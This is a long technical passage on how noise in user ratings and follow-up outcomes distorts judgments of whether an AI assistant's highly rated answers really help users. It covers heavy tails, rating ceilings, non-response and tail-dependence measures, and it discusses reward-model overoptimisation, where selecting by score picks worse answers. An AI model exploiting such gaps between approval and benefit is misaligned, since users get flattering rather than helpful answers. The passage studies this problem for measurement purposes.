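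Other raters give the same average rating as everyone else but exaggerate in both directions. If one rater in ten doubles every deviation from the average, those raters give 73% of the ratings above 3 and the same share of those below −3. Expected benefit hardly changes between ratings of 3 and 5. It is 1.86 at 3, 1.81 at 4 and 2.02 at 5. These errors aren't classical, because they grow as the answer gets further from the average.

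If each rater has judged many randomly assigned answers, the team can estimate each rater's average and spread and use them to put the ratings on a common scale. Without random assignment, a rater who sees only excellent medical answers will look lenient, and subtracting that rater's average would penalise the answers for being good. A lenient rater will also tend to be lenient again, so a second rating must come from someone else to expose the leniency.

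### Answers with few ratings

Popular answers may get ten ratings while obscure ones get only one. Averages of fewer ratings vary more, so answers with few ratings are overrepresented at both ends of the list.

Suppose half the answers in the noise world have one rating and the other half have ten, and each rating has noise of variance 1. Of the answers with an average rating above 3, 89% have a single rating. These single-rating answers have an average benefit of 1.75, compared with 3.01 for the answers with ten ratings and an average above 3. The same thing happens at the bottom of the list, where many of the answers that seem disastrous also have only one rating.

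This mixture flattens the curve even though every error is normally distributed. Expected benefit rises by 0.71 between average ratings of 0 and 1, but by only 0.36 between 3 and 4. Moderate averages come from both groups, while higher ones come mostly from answers with a single rating, whose line has a slope of 0.5 rather than the other group's 0.91. Shrinking each average according to its number of ratings before drawing the curve corrects this.

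### Scales with a top mark

Most rating scales have a top mark. Suppose there are no careless or lenient raters, noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the top mark corresponds to 2 in the units of the model. Users who would have rated an answer higher give it the top mark. About 368 of ten thousand answers get this mark, and their average benefit is 1.96. Expected benefit just below the top mark is only 1.60, so a ceiling alone makes the curve jump up at the end.

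The ceiling removes the ranking among the best answers. If the team picks a hundred of the 368 answers at random, those hundred have an average benefit of 1.96. Without the ceiling, the hundred highest-rated answers would have averaged 2.38.

A ceiling on the rating scale can also hide a drop in expected benefit at the top. If 3% of raters are careless, as before, and the ceiling is at 3, expected benefit falls from 1.98 just below the top mark to 1.11 at the top mark. With a ceiling at 2, it rises slightly, from 1.55 to 1.61, because many careful ratings share the top mark with the careless ones. A curve that keeps rising up to five stars is therefore weak evidence against careless ratings.

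A bounded quantity can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, as Kwa and colleagues note. They count it as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the term differently, for scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. There, a heavy tail means that many answers score near the maximum, which resembles the effect of a ceiling more than the effect of a few very large errors.

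### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues study error in a reward model, which is a stable gap rather than transient noise. Their theorems apply to both kinds of error because they depend only on the error's distribution. The two kinds need different remedies, but a bend caused by a few careless users looks exactly like one caused by a few answers with an enormous stable gap. Fresh ratings would distinguish them. Answers first rated 5 would average about 0.3 when rated again if careless users caused the bend, and close to 5 if a stable gap did.

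In 2024, Kwa and colleagues also checked whether scores from two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, have light or heavy tails. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal, while Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but found only modest rewards on extremely improbable sequences. They concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails.

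This test examined scores rather than errors, because nobody knew the true value of the texts. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Tails are also hard to estimate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the large-sample standard error of a common measure of tail shape, ξ, as (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of values above a high threshold. ξ is 0 for an exponential tail and positive for a power law. With a hundred such values, the standard error is about 0.1, so an exponential tail is hard to tell from one that falls like 1/x⁵, for which ξ is 0.2.

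Later tests have mostly supported the finding of light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics. The full distributions were skewed and had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores well in all nine additional cases. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created heavy tails artificially for some of their experiments. One method was a power transformation, which changed the tail but kept the scores in the same order, so the shape of the scores should be interpreted with caution.

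Gui and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing each answer's rank with whether it was correct. They used 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. With Eurus-RM-7B, picking the higher-scoring of two programs raised the share that were correct, but picking the highest-scoring of 32 left that share 5.9 percentage points below its peak at two. With three other models, picking by score lowered the share even when there were only two programs. One of the three was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, like the one whose scores had looked light-tailed in 2024.

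None of these tests measures the noise in human ratings. Users can make errors that reward models don't, such as misclicks, so the light tails of reward models are no reason to expect light tails in users' ratings.

### When the error depends on benefit

The theorems assume that error is independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. Raters may agree about excellent answers but disagree widely about mediocre ones. An answer full of confidently stated mistakes may delight a beginner and annoy an expert.

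Kwa and colleagues offer a counterexample in which the error has mean zero at every level of true value and is never heavy-tailed. True values are normal with variance 1. Items within one standard deviation of the average have normal error with variance 4, and all other items have no error. If the same error applied to every item, Theorem 6 would guarantee unlimited benefit at high thresholds. Here it doesn't, because the best items are rated with perfect accuracy, so extreme ratings come almost entirely from middling items with lucky errors. Direct calculation gives an expected benefit of 0.87 at a rating of 2, 0.45 at 3 and 0.29 at 4. The paper puts the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because the better items in the middle group need a smaller error to reach a given rating. The highest ratings therefore go to items at the group's upper edge, one standard deviation above the average.

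Gui and colleagues prove a related result for normal errors whose spread varies with the true value. At extreme scores, the expected true value approaches the one at which the errors have the largest spread. If the worst answers have the noisiest ratings, the highest ratings will eventually belong to them. In simulations of this case, selecting by rating ended up worse than choosing at random. The failure was hard to detect from overall accuracy, since one failing set of scores still had a rank accuracy of 0.828.

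There is some evidence of this pattern in reward models. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) tested six of the better-ranked models and found that correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance. Even if scores are normally distributed, a larger variance can put incorrect answers at the top despite their lower average.

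With heavy tails, dependence between error and value can do even more damage. Under Theorem 5, the selected items are average in value. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where large errors occur mainly on low-value items, and the expected value of the selected items falls to the minimum. In their example, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so whether lighter tails are safer depends on how error and value are related.

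Dependence may also explain why true reward fell as optimisation continued in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models, and light-tailed independent error should not produce such a fall. They think the most likely explanation is that answers with large errors also had features that made them bad.

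## Errors in the delayed outcome

The follow-up survey contains errors too, often larger ones than the ratings do. Yet a classical error in the outcome does much less harm than the same error in the rating. If u has mean zero and is independent of everything else, then

E[Y | R = r] = E[B | R = r] + E[u | R = r] = E[B | R = r]

slope of Y on R = Cov(B + u, R) / Var(R) = Cov(B, R) / (Var(B) + Var(g) + Var(e)).

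In the first line, the average outcome at each rating equals the average benefit at that rating. The team sorted the answers by rating, and a rating doesn't predict who will lose a job three weeks later, so good and bad luck in the outcome average out. In the second line, noise in the rating flattens the slope, as before, but Var(u) doesn't appear. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls the flattening the "iron law of econometrics" and notes that classical error in the outcome only reduces precision.

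That loss of precision can be large. In the noise world, the average benefit of the top hundred answers has a standard error of 0.07 if the team measures benefit perfectly, and 0.12 if u has variance 1. According to *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019), a trial with a noisy outcome needs its original sample size divided by the outcome's reliability. That reliability is 0.5 over all answers but only 0.35 within the top hundred, because their benefits vary less. The team would need about 280 top answers to estimate their average benefit as precisely as it could from 100 perfect measurements.

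Careless users are also less of a problem at follow-up. When 3% of ratings were wildly wrong, the best-rated group did worse than the group below it. If 3% of follow-up reports are equally wrong, but too high as often as too low, the expected curve doesn't change. The misleading outcome errors are those that depend on the benefit, the rating or whether the user replies.

### Ceilings and cautious reports

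Follow-up scales can have a ceiling too. In the noise world, if benefit is measured perfectly except that the scale stops at 1.5, the average outcome rises by 0.90 between ratings of 0 and 2 but by only 0.50 between 2 and 4. Without the ceiling, it would rise by 1.00 over each interval. (These and the other figures for the team's answers are calculated from the model.) The outcome ceiling makes the curve bend down at the end, unlike the ceiling on the rating scale, which made it jump up. The team would expect to see the same downward bend if users overrated the most pleasing answers.

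A ceiling shows up in the share of outcomes at the top mark, which here rises from 2% at a rating of 0 to 24% at 2 and 76% at 4. Economists often handle capped outcomes with the Tobit model, which treats a value at the cap as "at least this much". But Stapleton and Young (1984) show in *Censored Normal Regression with Measurement Error on the Dependent Variable* that the usual Tobit estimate stays wrong even in very large samples if the outcomes below the cap contain random error, as survey answers always do. Some of the alternatives they examine don't have this problem. A scale with more room at the top would avoid the problem altogether.

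People also tend to report values that are closer to the average than the true values are. Bound and Krueger compared the earnings that heads of households reported in a US survey with their Social Security records over two years, and found that high earners tended to understate their earnings and low earners to overstate them. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz (2001), in *Measurement error in survey data*, review many such comparisons and report the same pattern "quite often". Errors in the survey answers may not always explain this pattern. Hyslop and Townsend (2018) also found it in matched earnings data, but only when they assumed that the administrative records had no errors.

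Whether such a pull creates a bend depends on its form. If users report 60% of every deviation from the average, the slope in the noise world falls from 0.5 to 0.3 at every rating, and the line stays straight. Nab and colleagues prove the general rule for trials. If the measured outcome equals θ₀ + θ₁ × truth + noise, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by θ₁. A proportional pull can therefore be mistaken for misalignment. After correcting for noise in the ratings, the team would find a slope of 0.6 instead of 1 and would attribute the difference to the users' approval, when their survey answers had caused it. To avoid this, the team can measure some outcomes both by survey and by a better method, estimate θ₁ from those, and divide the slope by it.

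The curve flattens at high ratings if users understate higher outcomes by a larger proportion. For example, if users report outcomes honestly up to 1 but count only half of anything beyond that, the average reported outcome rises by 0.86 between ratings of 0 and 2, but by only 0.63 between ratings of 2 and 4.

Hyslop and Imbens (2000), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, suggest that people may report this way because they know they are unsure and give their best estimate, which lies nearer the average than the truth does. Someone asked whether last month's advice about sleep helped may not know, and answer "a bit". They show that with such reports the usual asymmetry reverses, so that error in the outcome flattens the slope and error in the rating does not. A user who has already allowed for their own uncertainty has in effect applied Kelley's formula before rating.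 If every user in the noise world did so, the top 1% of ratings would average 1.88, the same as their average benefit, and there would be no shortfall.

Yes-or-no outcomes need separate treatment because the true answer determines the direction of any error. Hausman describes a study of job changes in which about 6% of people who had kept their job appeared to have changed it, and about 31% of those who had changed jobs appeared to have stayed. If the team's survey had the same error rates, the share of users reporting that an answer helped would be 0.06 + 0.63 × the true share. If 90% of top-rated answers and 50% of average ones really helped, the survey would show roughly 63% and 38%, reducing the difference from 40 points to about 25.

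### Users who never reply

Some users don't reply to the follow-up. If whether they reply depends only on the rating they gave, the average outcome at each rating is still correct, though the team has less data for some ratings. Non-response can bias these averages when it depends on how things turned out. The table shows two opposite cases of this in the noise world, with benefit measured perfectly among those who reply.

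| | Rating 0 | Rating 2 | Rating 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average if everyone replies | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Average if users with benefit below 0 never reply | 0.56 | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| Share missing | 50% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Average if users with benefit above 2 never reply | −0.01 | 0.89 | 1.44 |
| Share missing | 0.2% | 8% | 50% |

In the first case, disappointed users have left the service. The users who remain make poorly rated answers look better than they were, and the curve gets steeper towards the top, which could hide a real bend. In the second case, users whose problem is solved have no reason to come back, so the curve flattens at the top even though approval and benefit agree perfectly.

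Follow-up can easily become selective, as studies of AI companions show. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) invited only participants who had completed the full study to the survey four weeks later, so anyone who quit early because the chatbot bored them would be missing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) started from 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and invited those who had agreed to further contact.

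The team should at least compare reply rates across ratings, though equal rates don't rule out bias, since different kinds of user may be silent at different ratings. A better check is to pick some of the silent users at random and try much harder to reach them. If that isn't possible, the team can calculate how much the missing outcomes could change the average. If 30 of the top 100 users don't reply, and their outcomes were on average one standard deviation worse than the others', the true average is 0.3 standard deviations lower than the average among those who replied.

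### Outcomes with a few enormous values

Some benefits are very uneven. Most advice on running a small shop helps little, but occasionally a piece of it saves the shop. Suppose an ordinary answer brings a gain of 1 and a rare one brings 200. Each of the hundred top-rated answers has a 1 in 100 chance of being the rare kind, and each of the other 9,900 has a 1 in 200 chance. The top group is then better, with an expected gain of 2.99 per answer against 2.00. But there is a 37% chance that none of the hundred is a rare success. In that case the top group averages 1, about half the expected gain of the rest, and ratings and outcomes seem to diverge purely by chance.

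It is tempting to tame such data, and each way of doing so changes the question:

- **The median** describes the typical answer. It is 1 in both groups, so it misses the whole advantage of the top group.
- **Trimming**, which discards the most extreme outcomes, asks about answers that didn't do anything remarkable. Cutting the best 2% from each group would usually remove every rare success.
- **Logarithms** turn the question into one about proportional gains. The top group's advantage shrinks from about 50% to about 3%, and an answer certain to bring 2 would now beat the top group. Logarithms also can't handle answers that did no good or did harm.

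None of these is wrong if it matches what the team cares about. A company that wants most users to benefit slightly may reasonably prefer the median. Rare successes account for most of the total good done, so a company that cares about that total should report the mean with its wide uncertainty and collect a larger top group.

Classical error, which leaves averages unbiased, can also bias medians and logarithms. An error with mean zero in pounds doesn't have mean zero in log pounds. Quantile regression fits lines to percentiles of the outcome instead of its mean, and noise in the outcome mixes those percentiles together. In Hausman's simulation, the true slope was 0.01 at the 10th percentile and 0.80 at the 90th. After he added normal noise to the outcome, the estimates were 0.28 and 0.37, so most of the difference disappeared. Hausman, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in the Dependent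 Variable of Quantile Regression Models*, explain that the median can be free of this bias if both the error and the effects are symmetric. They also found the bias in wage data. With the usual method, an extra year of education in 2000 seemed to pay about twice as much at the top of the wage distribution as elsewhere. After correction, it seemed to pay more than three times as much.

### What a longer delay adds

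Waiting longer to measure the outcome gives a benefit time to appear, but it also allows more unrelated events, such as moving house or falling ill, to affect the user's well-being. Suppose these events add 0.25 to the variance of u each week. (Real well-being tends to recover from shocks, so assuming steady growth for a year is probably too pessimistic.) In the noise world, the slope of outcome on rating is 0.5 both after four weeks and after a year, but the correlation drops from 0.50 to 0.19 and the standard error of the top hundred's average rises from 0.12 to 0.37.

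A falling slope would therefore be evidence that the benefit of well-rated answers wears off, as long as the outcome scale means the same thing at both times, but a falling correlation would not. In *Living with AI Companions*, the second survey came an average of 362.5 days after the first, with a standard deviation of 88.2 days, so some participants had months longer than others for other things to happen to them.

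Averaging several measurements of the outcome reduces the short-lived part of the error. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a trial in which regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants, collected eleven daily surveys of mood and socialising, and another survey two weeks after the trial ended. Averaging eleven reports would cut purely daily noise to an eleventh of its variance. But if half the error variance comes from something that lasts throughout, such as a lost job, the average still has about 55% of the error variance of a single report.

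### The same person reports twice

The argument so far assumes that u is independent of e. This may not hold in the team's study, because the same user gives the rating and fills in the follow-up, and a cheerful person may be generous both times. Bound and Krueger found that people's errors about their earnings in one year were correlated with their errors in the next, so a personal tendency to misreport can last longer than a follow-up period of a few weeks. The epidemiology methods review *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* treats self-reports of cause and effect on one questionnaire as an exception to the rule that random error weakens associations.

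If the errors are correlated, the slope becomes

(Var(B) + Cov(e, u)) / Var(R),

again with g independent of B and u. Now take the half-and-half world, where the stable gap and the noise in a rating each have variance 0.5. Let all of that noise be the user's cheerfulness, and let it carry over in full to the follow-up. The slope rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the top 1% show an average outcome of 2.83. A second rating of the same answers by other users also averages 2.83. The team would put the two figures side by side and conclude that approval and benefit agree. Real benefit is 1.88, so users overrate these answers by almost a full standard deviation, and correlated errors have hidden all of it.

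The errors in the rating and the later outcome can also run in opposite directions. A user who overrates an answer in early enthusiasm may later feel let down and mark it too harshly. With a covariance of −0.5 between the two errors in the noise world, the top group's outcome falls from 1.88 to 0.94, so ratings and outcomes appear to diverge when they don't.

Taking the two measurements from different sources fixes this. If another user rates the answer and the original user reports the outcome, the original user's cheerfulness no longer affects both, and the figure in the half-and-half world returns to 1.88. A second reader may not be able to judge advice about someone's private life well. In that case, it is better to replace the self-reported outcome with a record, such as an exam result or a refund.

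Small differences in how people report an outcome can cause large errors in the estimated effect. Nab and colleagues simulated a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy with a true effect of 6.9 grams of haemoglobin per litre. A blood test that read 5% too high for everyone raised the estimate to 7.2. When only the women taking iron had that test, the estimate was 13.3, because the 5% applied to their whole haemoglobin level and not just to the improvement. A follow-up form that reminded only satisfied users of their earlier rating could cause a similar error. *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* considers diet studies in which self-report errors change over time or with treatment. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect between 0.6% and 89.8% of the time, depending on the scenario.

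### Shared noise across many experiments

Technology companies often test a change on some of their users and compare them with the rest. Measuring retention, such as whether users stay for a year, is slow, so companies look for a quick measure that predicts it, such as clicks or ratings. A natural way to choose this proxy is to plot the estimated effects of past experiments on the proxy against their estimated effects on retention. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that noise shared by the two measures can badly distort this plot.

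Each estimated effect is the difference between two group averages. If n users split evenly into two groups, the sampling errors of two such estimates have a covariance of 4Ω/n, where Ω is the covariance of the two measures across individual users. Hence

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + 4Ω/n.

Keen users click more and stay longer, so Ω is positive. Whenever chance puts a few extra keen users in the group that gets the change, both estimates go up, even if the change did nothing. Running more experiments of the same size doesn't help, since the second term depends only on the number of users in each experiment.

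*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) gives settings for a simulation with a million users in each group and a correlation of 0.8 between true effects on the proxy and on the long-term measure. Multiplying out the numbers gives a covariance of 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the true effects and the same for the shared noise, so half of the apparent relationship is spurious even with two million users per experiment. With a tenth as many users, the noise term would be ten times the true one. If the true relationship were equally strong but negative, as when more sensational headlines raise clicks and drive subscribers away, the plot would show no relationship at a million users per group and a positive one at any smaller number.

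Bibaut and colleagues' simplest correction is to estimate Ω from the company's whole user base and subtract 4Ω/n. This assumes that Ω is the same in every experiment. When it isn't, a jackknife, which pairs each user's data with an average that leaves that user out, can correct the same error but takes more computation. A third method, limited information maximum likelihood, is more precise in small samples but gives wrong estimates if a change affects retention other than through the proxy. That is a serious weakness here, because such effects are one way that approval and benefit diverge.

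The researchers tried the subtraction on 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each experiment from 15 million users to one million, the uncorrected slope became about 50% steeper. The correction removed about 63% of the median error in the covariance, but the researchers had to treat the corrected estimate from the full-sized experiments as the truth, so the 63% figure partly assumes that the method works.

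Chou and colleagues address the same problem by splitting users. They choose the winning version in each experiment using one group of users and measure its long-term effect on the rest, so chance variation in the second group's results cannot affect the choice. In the simulation, the uncorrected method ranked a bad proxy above a good one when experiments were small, while splitting gave the correct ranking at every size. The estimates from splitting are slightly pessimistic because the choice rests on fewer users than the company would have in practice. Using 123 past tests at Netflix, they estimated that a new launch rule would have raised long-term gains by about 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. Netflix adopted the rule on this fairly weak evidence. The rule had also looked far better than another new one in the uncorrected figures, but the two looked about equally good after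 splitting.

The team could use the same design to compare versions of its assistant. It would use half of the users to estimate each version's effect on ratings and the other half to estimate its effect on later benefit.

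## Measures of tail agreement and what noise does to them

The team could count how many of its hundred top-rated answers are also among the hundred with the best outcomes, instead of comparing averages. The share of answers that are in both groups is the top-group overlap. It depends only on how the answers rank, so stars and well-being points don't need a common scale. It is also the same whichever group you start from. If 27 answers are in both groups, each group has 73 answers that the other lacks.

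Without a stable gap or any error, the overlap would be 100%. The table shows how far it falls in the noise world with one rating per answer. The noisy outcome has an error of variance 1. (These and the other figures for the team's answers are calculated from the model.)

| Cut-off | Rating and true benefit | Rating and noisy outcome | Two unrelated measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 47% | 32% | 10% |
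| Top 1% | 27% | 13% | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 17% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Top 0.01% | 10% | 2% | 0.01% |

Noise alone produces the 13% overlap here, so an overlap this low doesn't prove that users can't recognise a good answer. Most of the misses are also near misses. Of the hundred top-rated answers, 27 are in the top 1% by benefit, but 79 are in the top 10%. A top-rated answer that ranks 101st on benefit lowers the overlap as much as one that ranks last.

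Classical error in the outcome leaves average outcomes unbiased, but it halves the overlap because luck puts some answers in the top hundred by outcome. The team should therefore compare its overlap with the figure that noise would produce, not with 100%. Averaging four ratings per answer would raise the overlap with true benefit from 27% to 53%.

The misalignment world gives the same table because its scatterplot of ratings and outcomes is the same. The two worlds differ in how much two independent ratings of the same answers overlap at the top. In the noise world, 13% of the top 1% by first rating are also in the top 1% by second rating. This overlap is 32% if the stable gap and the noise have equal variance, and 100% in the misalignment world.

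### The limit as the cut-off rises

The tail dependence coefficient is the value that the overlap approaches as the cut-off gets stricter:

coefficient = limit, as q → 0, of P(outcome in its top fraction q | rating in its top fraction q).

Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, credit the idea to Masaaki Sibuya in 1960. For normal variables the coefficient is zero unless the correlation is perfect, so the first two columns of percentages in the table both end at zero.

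Measures with a coefficient of zero can still be related in the tail. At a cut-off of one in 10,000, the overlap between rating and benefit is still about a thousand times what chance would give. Engelke, Opitz and Wadsworth (2018), in *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions*, use a second number, η, to describe how fast the overlap declines. The chance that an item is in the top fraction q on both measures is roughly q^(1/η), so the overlap shrinks roughly as q^(1/η − 1). For unrelated measures η is 0.5, and for normal variables with correlation ρ it is (1 + ρ)/2. Once the cut-off is strict enough, making it ten times stricter multiplies the overlap by about 0.67 if the correlation is 0.71, by about 0.46 if it is 0.50, and by 0.1 if the measures are unrelated.

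### Signals and noise with power-law tails

The coefficient can be well above zero when benefit has a heavy tail. Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, studied a stock whose return equals a multiple of the market's return plus independent noise. A rating in the noise world has the same form, with benefit in place of the market. Suppose that benefit and noise both have power-law tails with the same index α, so that the chance of exceeding a large value x falls as x^(−α). Their result is then

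coefficient = 1 / (1 + (noise scale / signal scale)^α).

If the index is 3 and the noise has half the scale of the benefit, the coefficient is 1/(1 + 1/8), or 0.89. If the noise has twice the scale, the coefficient is 1/(1 + 8), or 0.11.

The formula holds because, with heavy tails, an extreme rating nearly always contains one extreme term, either benefit or noise. If noise has twice the scale of benefit, it exceeds a high threshold 2³ = 8 times as often. One extreme rating in nine then comes from an extremely beneficial answer, and the other eight come from answers of ordinary benefit.

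Noise in the outcome reduces tail agreement less here than in the normal case. Malevergne and Sornette's later note, *Hedging Extreme Co-Movements*, shows that the tail-dependence coefficient between two noisy measures of one signal is the smaller of their coefficients with the signal. Engelke and colleagues give an example with the same result for two measures with equally heavy noise. If ratings have a coefficient of 0.89 with benefit, and the outcome has the same amount of noise, then the coefficient between ratings and outcome is also 0.89. An answer without extreme benefit could top both lists only if two independent errors, one in its rating and one in its outcome, were both extreme and in its favor.

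If the signal is normally distributed, any continuous noise, however small, reduces the coefficient to zero. Nearly all the answers above a very high cut-off on benefit are only just above it, and far more answers are slightly below it. Small positive errors raise the ratings of enough of these lower answers to fill the top of the ratings and displace the answers above the cut-off.

A stable gap between rating and benefit has the same effect as noise. If benefit is normally distributed and rating differs from it only by a tiny continuous gap, the coefficient is zero even though the ratings are almost perfect. So we can't tell from a zero coefficient whether the cause is noise or misalignment, or whether the problem is serious or negligible.

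### Two errors in the 2002 preprint

The 2002 preprint containing these results has two errors. One concerns power-law tails with different indices. The preprint gives a coefficient of 0 when the signal's index is smaller than the noise's and 1 when it is larger, which reverses the two cases. A smaller index means a heavier tail, and if benefit has the heavier tail, nearly all extreme ratings come from extreme benefit, so the coefficient must be 1. Malevergne and Sornette give the correct order in the later note, and Engelke and colleagues report the same order from a model by de Haan and Zhou in which two banks' losses share a common cause.

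The other error matters more for benefit, which may well be skewed without following a power law. Malevergne and Sornette claim that the coefficient is zero for every signal whose tail falls faster than any power law, including an exponential one. Krupskii, Huser and Genton (2015), in *Factor Copula Models for Replicated Spatial Data*, prove otherwise. They consider two measures of one signal, each with normal noise of variance 1. If the signal's tail falls roughly as exp(−θxᵃ), the coefficient is

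- 0 when a is greater than 1, as for a normal signal
- 2Φ(−θ√((1 − ρ)/2)) when a = 1, the exponential case
- 1 when a is between 0 and 1.

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ρ is the correlation between the two noises. If benefit is exponential with variance 1 and the noises are independent, the coefficient between rating and outcome is 2Φ(−0.71), or 0.48. The coefficient between rating and benefit is 0.62.

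The mistake is in one step of the proof, where Malevergne and Sornette multiply the signal's density at a high value by that value, divide by the chance of exceeding it, and say that the ratio stays bounded. For an exponential signal, the ratio equals θ times the value, so it grows without limit. Almost all the probability above a high cut-off lies just above it, and the proof leaves out that part. The later note repeats the claim.

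With normal noise, then, the dividing line is the exponential tail, not the power law. When benefit is exponential, answers slightly below a cut-off outnumber those above it by a fixed factor, so lucky answers can replace only some of the best ones. The preprint's error is as large as possible for a lognormal benefit, whose tail is heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law, because the preprint gives 0 while the results of Engelke and colleagues give 1.

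### Estimating a tail index from noisy data

To use the power-law formula, the team would need to know the tail index, α. The usual tool is the Hill estimator, which takes the k largest values, divides each by the smallest of them, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The average estimates 1/α.

The Hill estimator can still work when the data contain measurement error. Kim and Kokoszka (2020), in *Consistency of the Hill Estimator for Time Series Observed with Measurement Errors*, show that the estimate still converges to the true index, which essentially requires only that the errors have lighter tails than the signal. Kim and Kokoszka (2022), in *Asymptotic and finite sample properties of Hill-type estimators*, add that the usual confidence intervals stay valid in large samples if the errors' tails are light enough. The largest values are then large because of the signal, and a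 modest error barely changes their logarithms.

In samples of realistic size, the errors also have to be small. Kim and Kokoszka simulated samples of 500 and 2,000 observations with a true index of 2. The intervals remained reliable when the standard deviation of the errors was at most 2% of the signal's, and became sensitive to error above about 10%. For single ratings in the noise world, this ratio is 100%.

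The choice of k can matter more than the noise. With 500 observations from an exact power law, one automatic rule for choosing k gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value 95.3% of the time without errors, and 90.5% of the time with normally distributed errors whose spread was 30% of the signal's. On a slightly different distribution, another rule's intervals contained the true value only 18.7% of the time, even without errors. Kim and Kokoszka also applied four rules to the times between traffic disruptions on 28 internet links. For one link the estimates ranged from 1.31 to 5.34, and for eight links the four intervals had no value in common.

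If noise has a heavier tail than benefit, their sum inherits the noise's tail, and the estimator returns the noise's tail index with no sign of a problem. The team might then conclude that a few answers are enormously beneficial when the extreme ratings actually come from a few very careless users. The team can check for this by taking the difference between two independent ratings of the same answer, which contains only noise. If that difference has as heavy a tail as the ratings themselves, the team can't attribute the ratings' tail to benefit.

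### From the index to the coefficient

Malevergne and Sornette call direct estimation of the coefficient "essentially impossible", because the number of observations above the cut-off falls to zero as the cut-off rises. Frahm and colleagues note that a stricter cut-off brings the estimate closer to the limit but leaves fewer items to use. The alternative is to estimate an index and a ratio of scales from a larger part of the data and put them into the formula. This works only if the model is right.

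Malevergne and Sornette tried this on 20 large American stocks and the S&P 500 index. Even with 9,694 days of returns, they could only place most of the tail indices between 3 and 4. The difference hardly matters when noise has half the scale of the signal, since the coefficient is 0.89 with an index of 3 and 0.94 with an index of 4. When noise has twice the scale of the signal, the coefficient falls from 0.11 to 0.06 as the index goes from 3 to 4.

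They then counted how many of each stock's ten largest losses fell on the same days as the index's ten largest. Between 1980 and 2000, 19 of the 20 stocks had more shared losses than the formula predicted, partly because 12 of them had their worst loss on the same day, 19 October 1987. Between 1962 and 1979, 17 of the 20 had fewer than predicted. Most of the individual differences were within the range of chance, but within each period they were mostly in the same direction, which suggests that the model missed something about both periods.

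Contamination can also distort estimates of η, the speed at which overlap declines. *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* (2014) reports simulations in which adding some outliers from a distribution with η near zero lowered the ordinary estimates. A few users who give top marks to poor answers could lower the team's estimate in the same way.

### Why correlations among extremes mislead

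A correlation computed only among the top-rated answers is a poor measure of tail agreement, because range restriction lowers it even when the relationship between ratings and outcomes is unchanged at the top. Malevergne and Sornette show in *Investigating Extreme Dependences* that the correlation depends strongly on which items are selected. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the correlation among items above a high threshold v (in standard deviations) is approximately ρ/(v√(1 − ρ²)), which falls towards zero as v increases. If the selection also includes items below −v, the correlation instead rises towards 1.

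In the noise world with a noisy outcome, the correlation is 0.50 over all answers, 0.18 within the top 1%, and 0.84 in the top and bottom 1% taken together. The slope is the same in all three cases. A researcher who studies only the best answers could therefore report that ratings predict outcomes poorly at the extremes, while one who compares the best with the worst could report that they predict outcomes best there.

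The tail dependence coefficient also can't be inferred from the correlation among extremes. Malevergne and Sornette found that either can tend to zero while the other doesn't. When they selected on a signal with a power-law tail, the correlation rose towards 1 as the threshold increased, because the selected values spread out instead of bunching just above the threshold.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the decision the team has to make. The sample sizes below are for the noise world with a noisy outcome, except in the third row, which assumes power-law tails.

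| Question | Measure | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| How much good do the top-rated answers do? | Average outcome of the top 1% | 10,000 for a standard error of 0.12 |
| How many of the best answers does the list include? | Top-group overlap at 1% | About 48,000 for a margin of 3 percentage points |
| How heavy is the tail? | Tail index | About 19,000 for a margin of 0.5 around an index of 3.5 |
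| Does agreement fade further up? | Overlap at several cut-offs, or η | About 100,000 to detect the drop between the top 1% and the top 0.1% |

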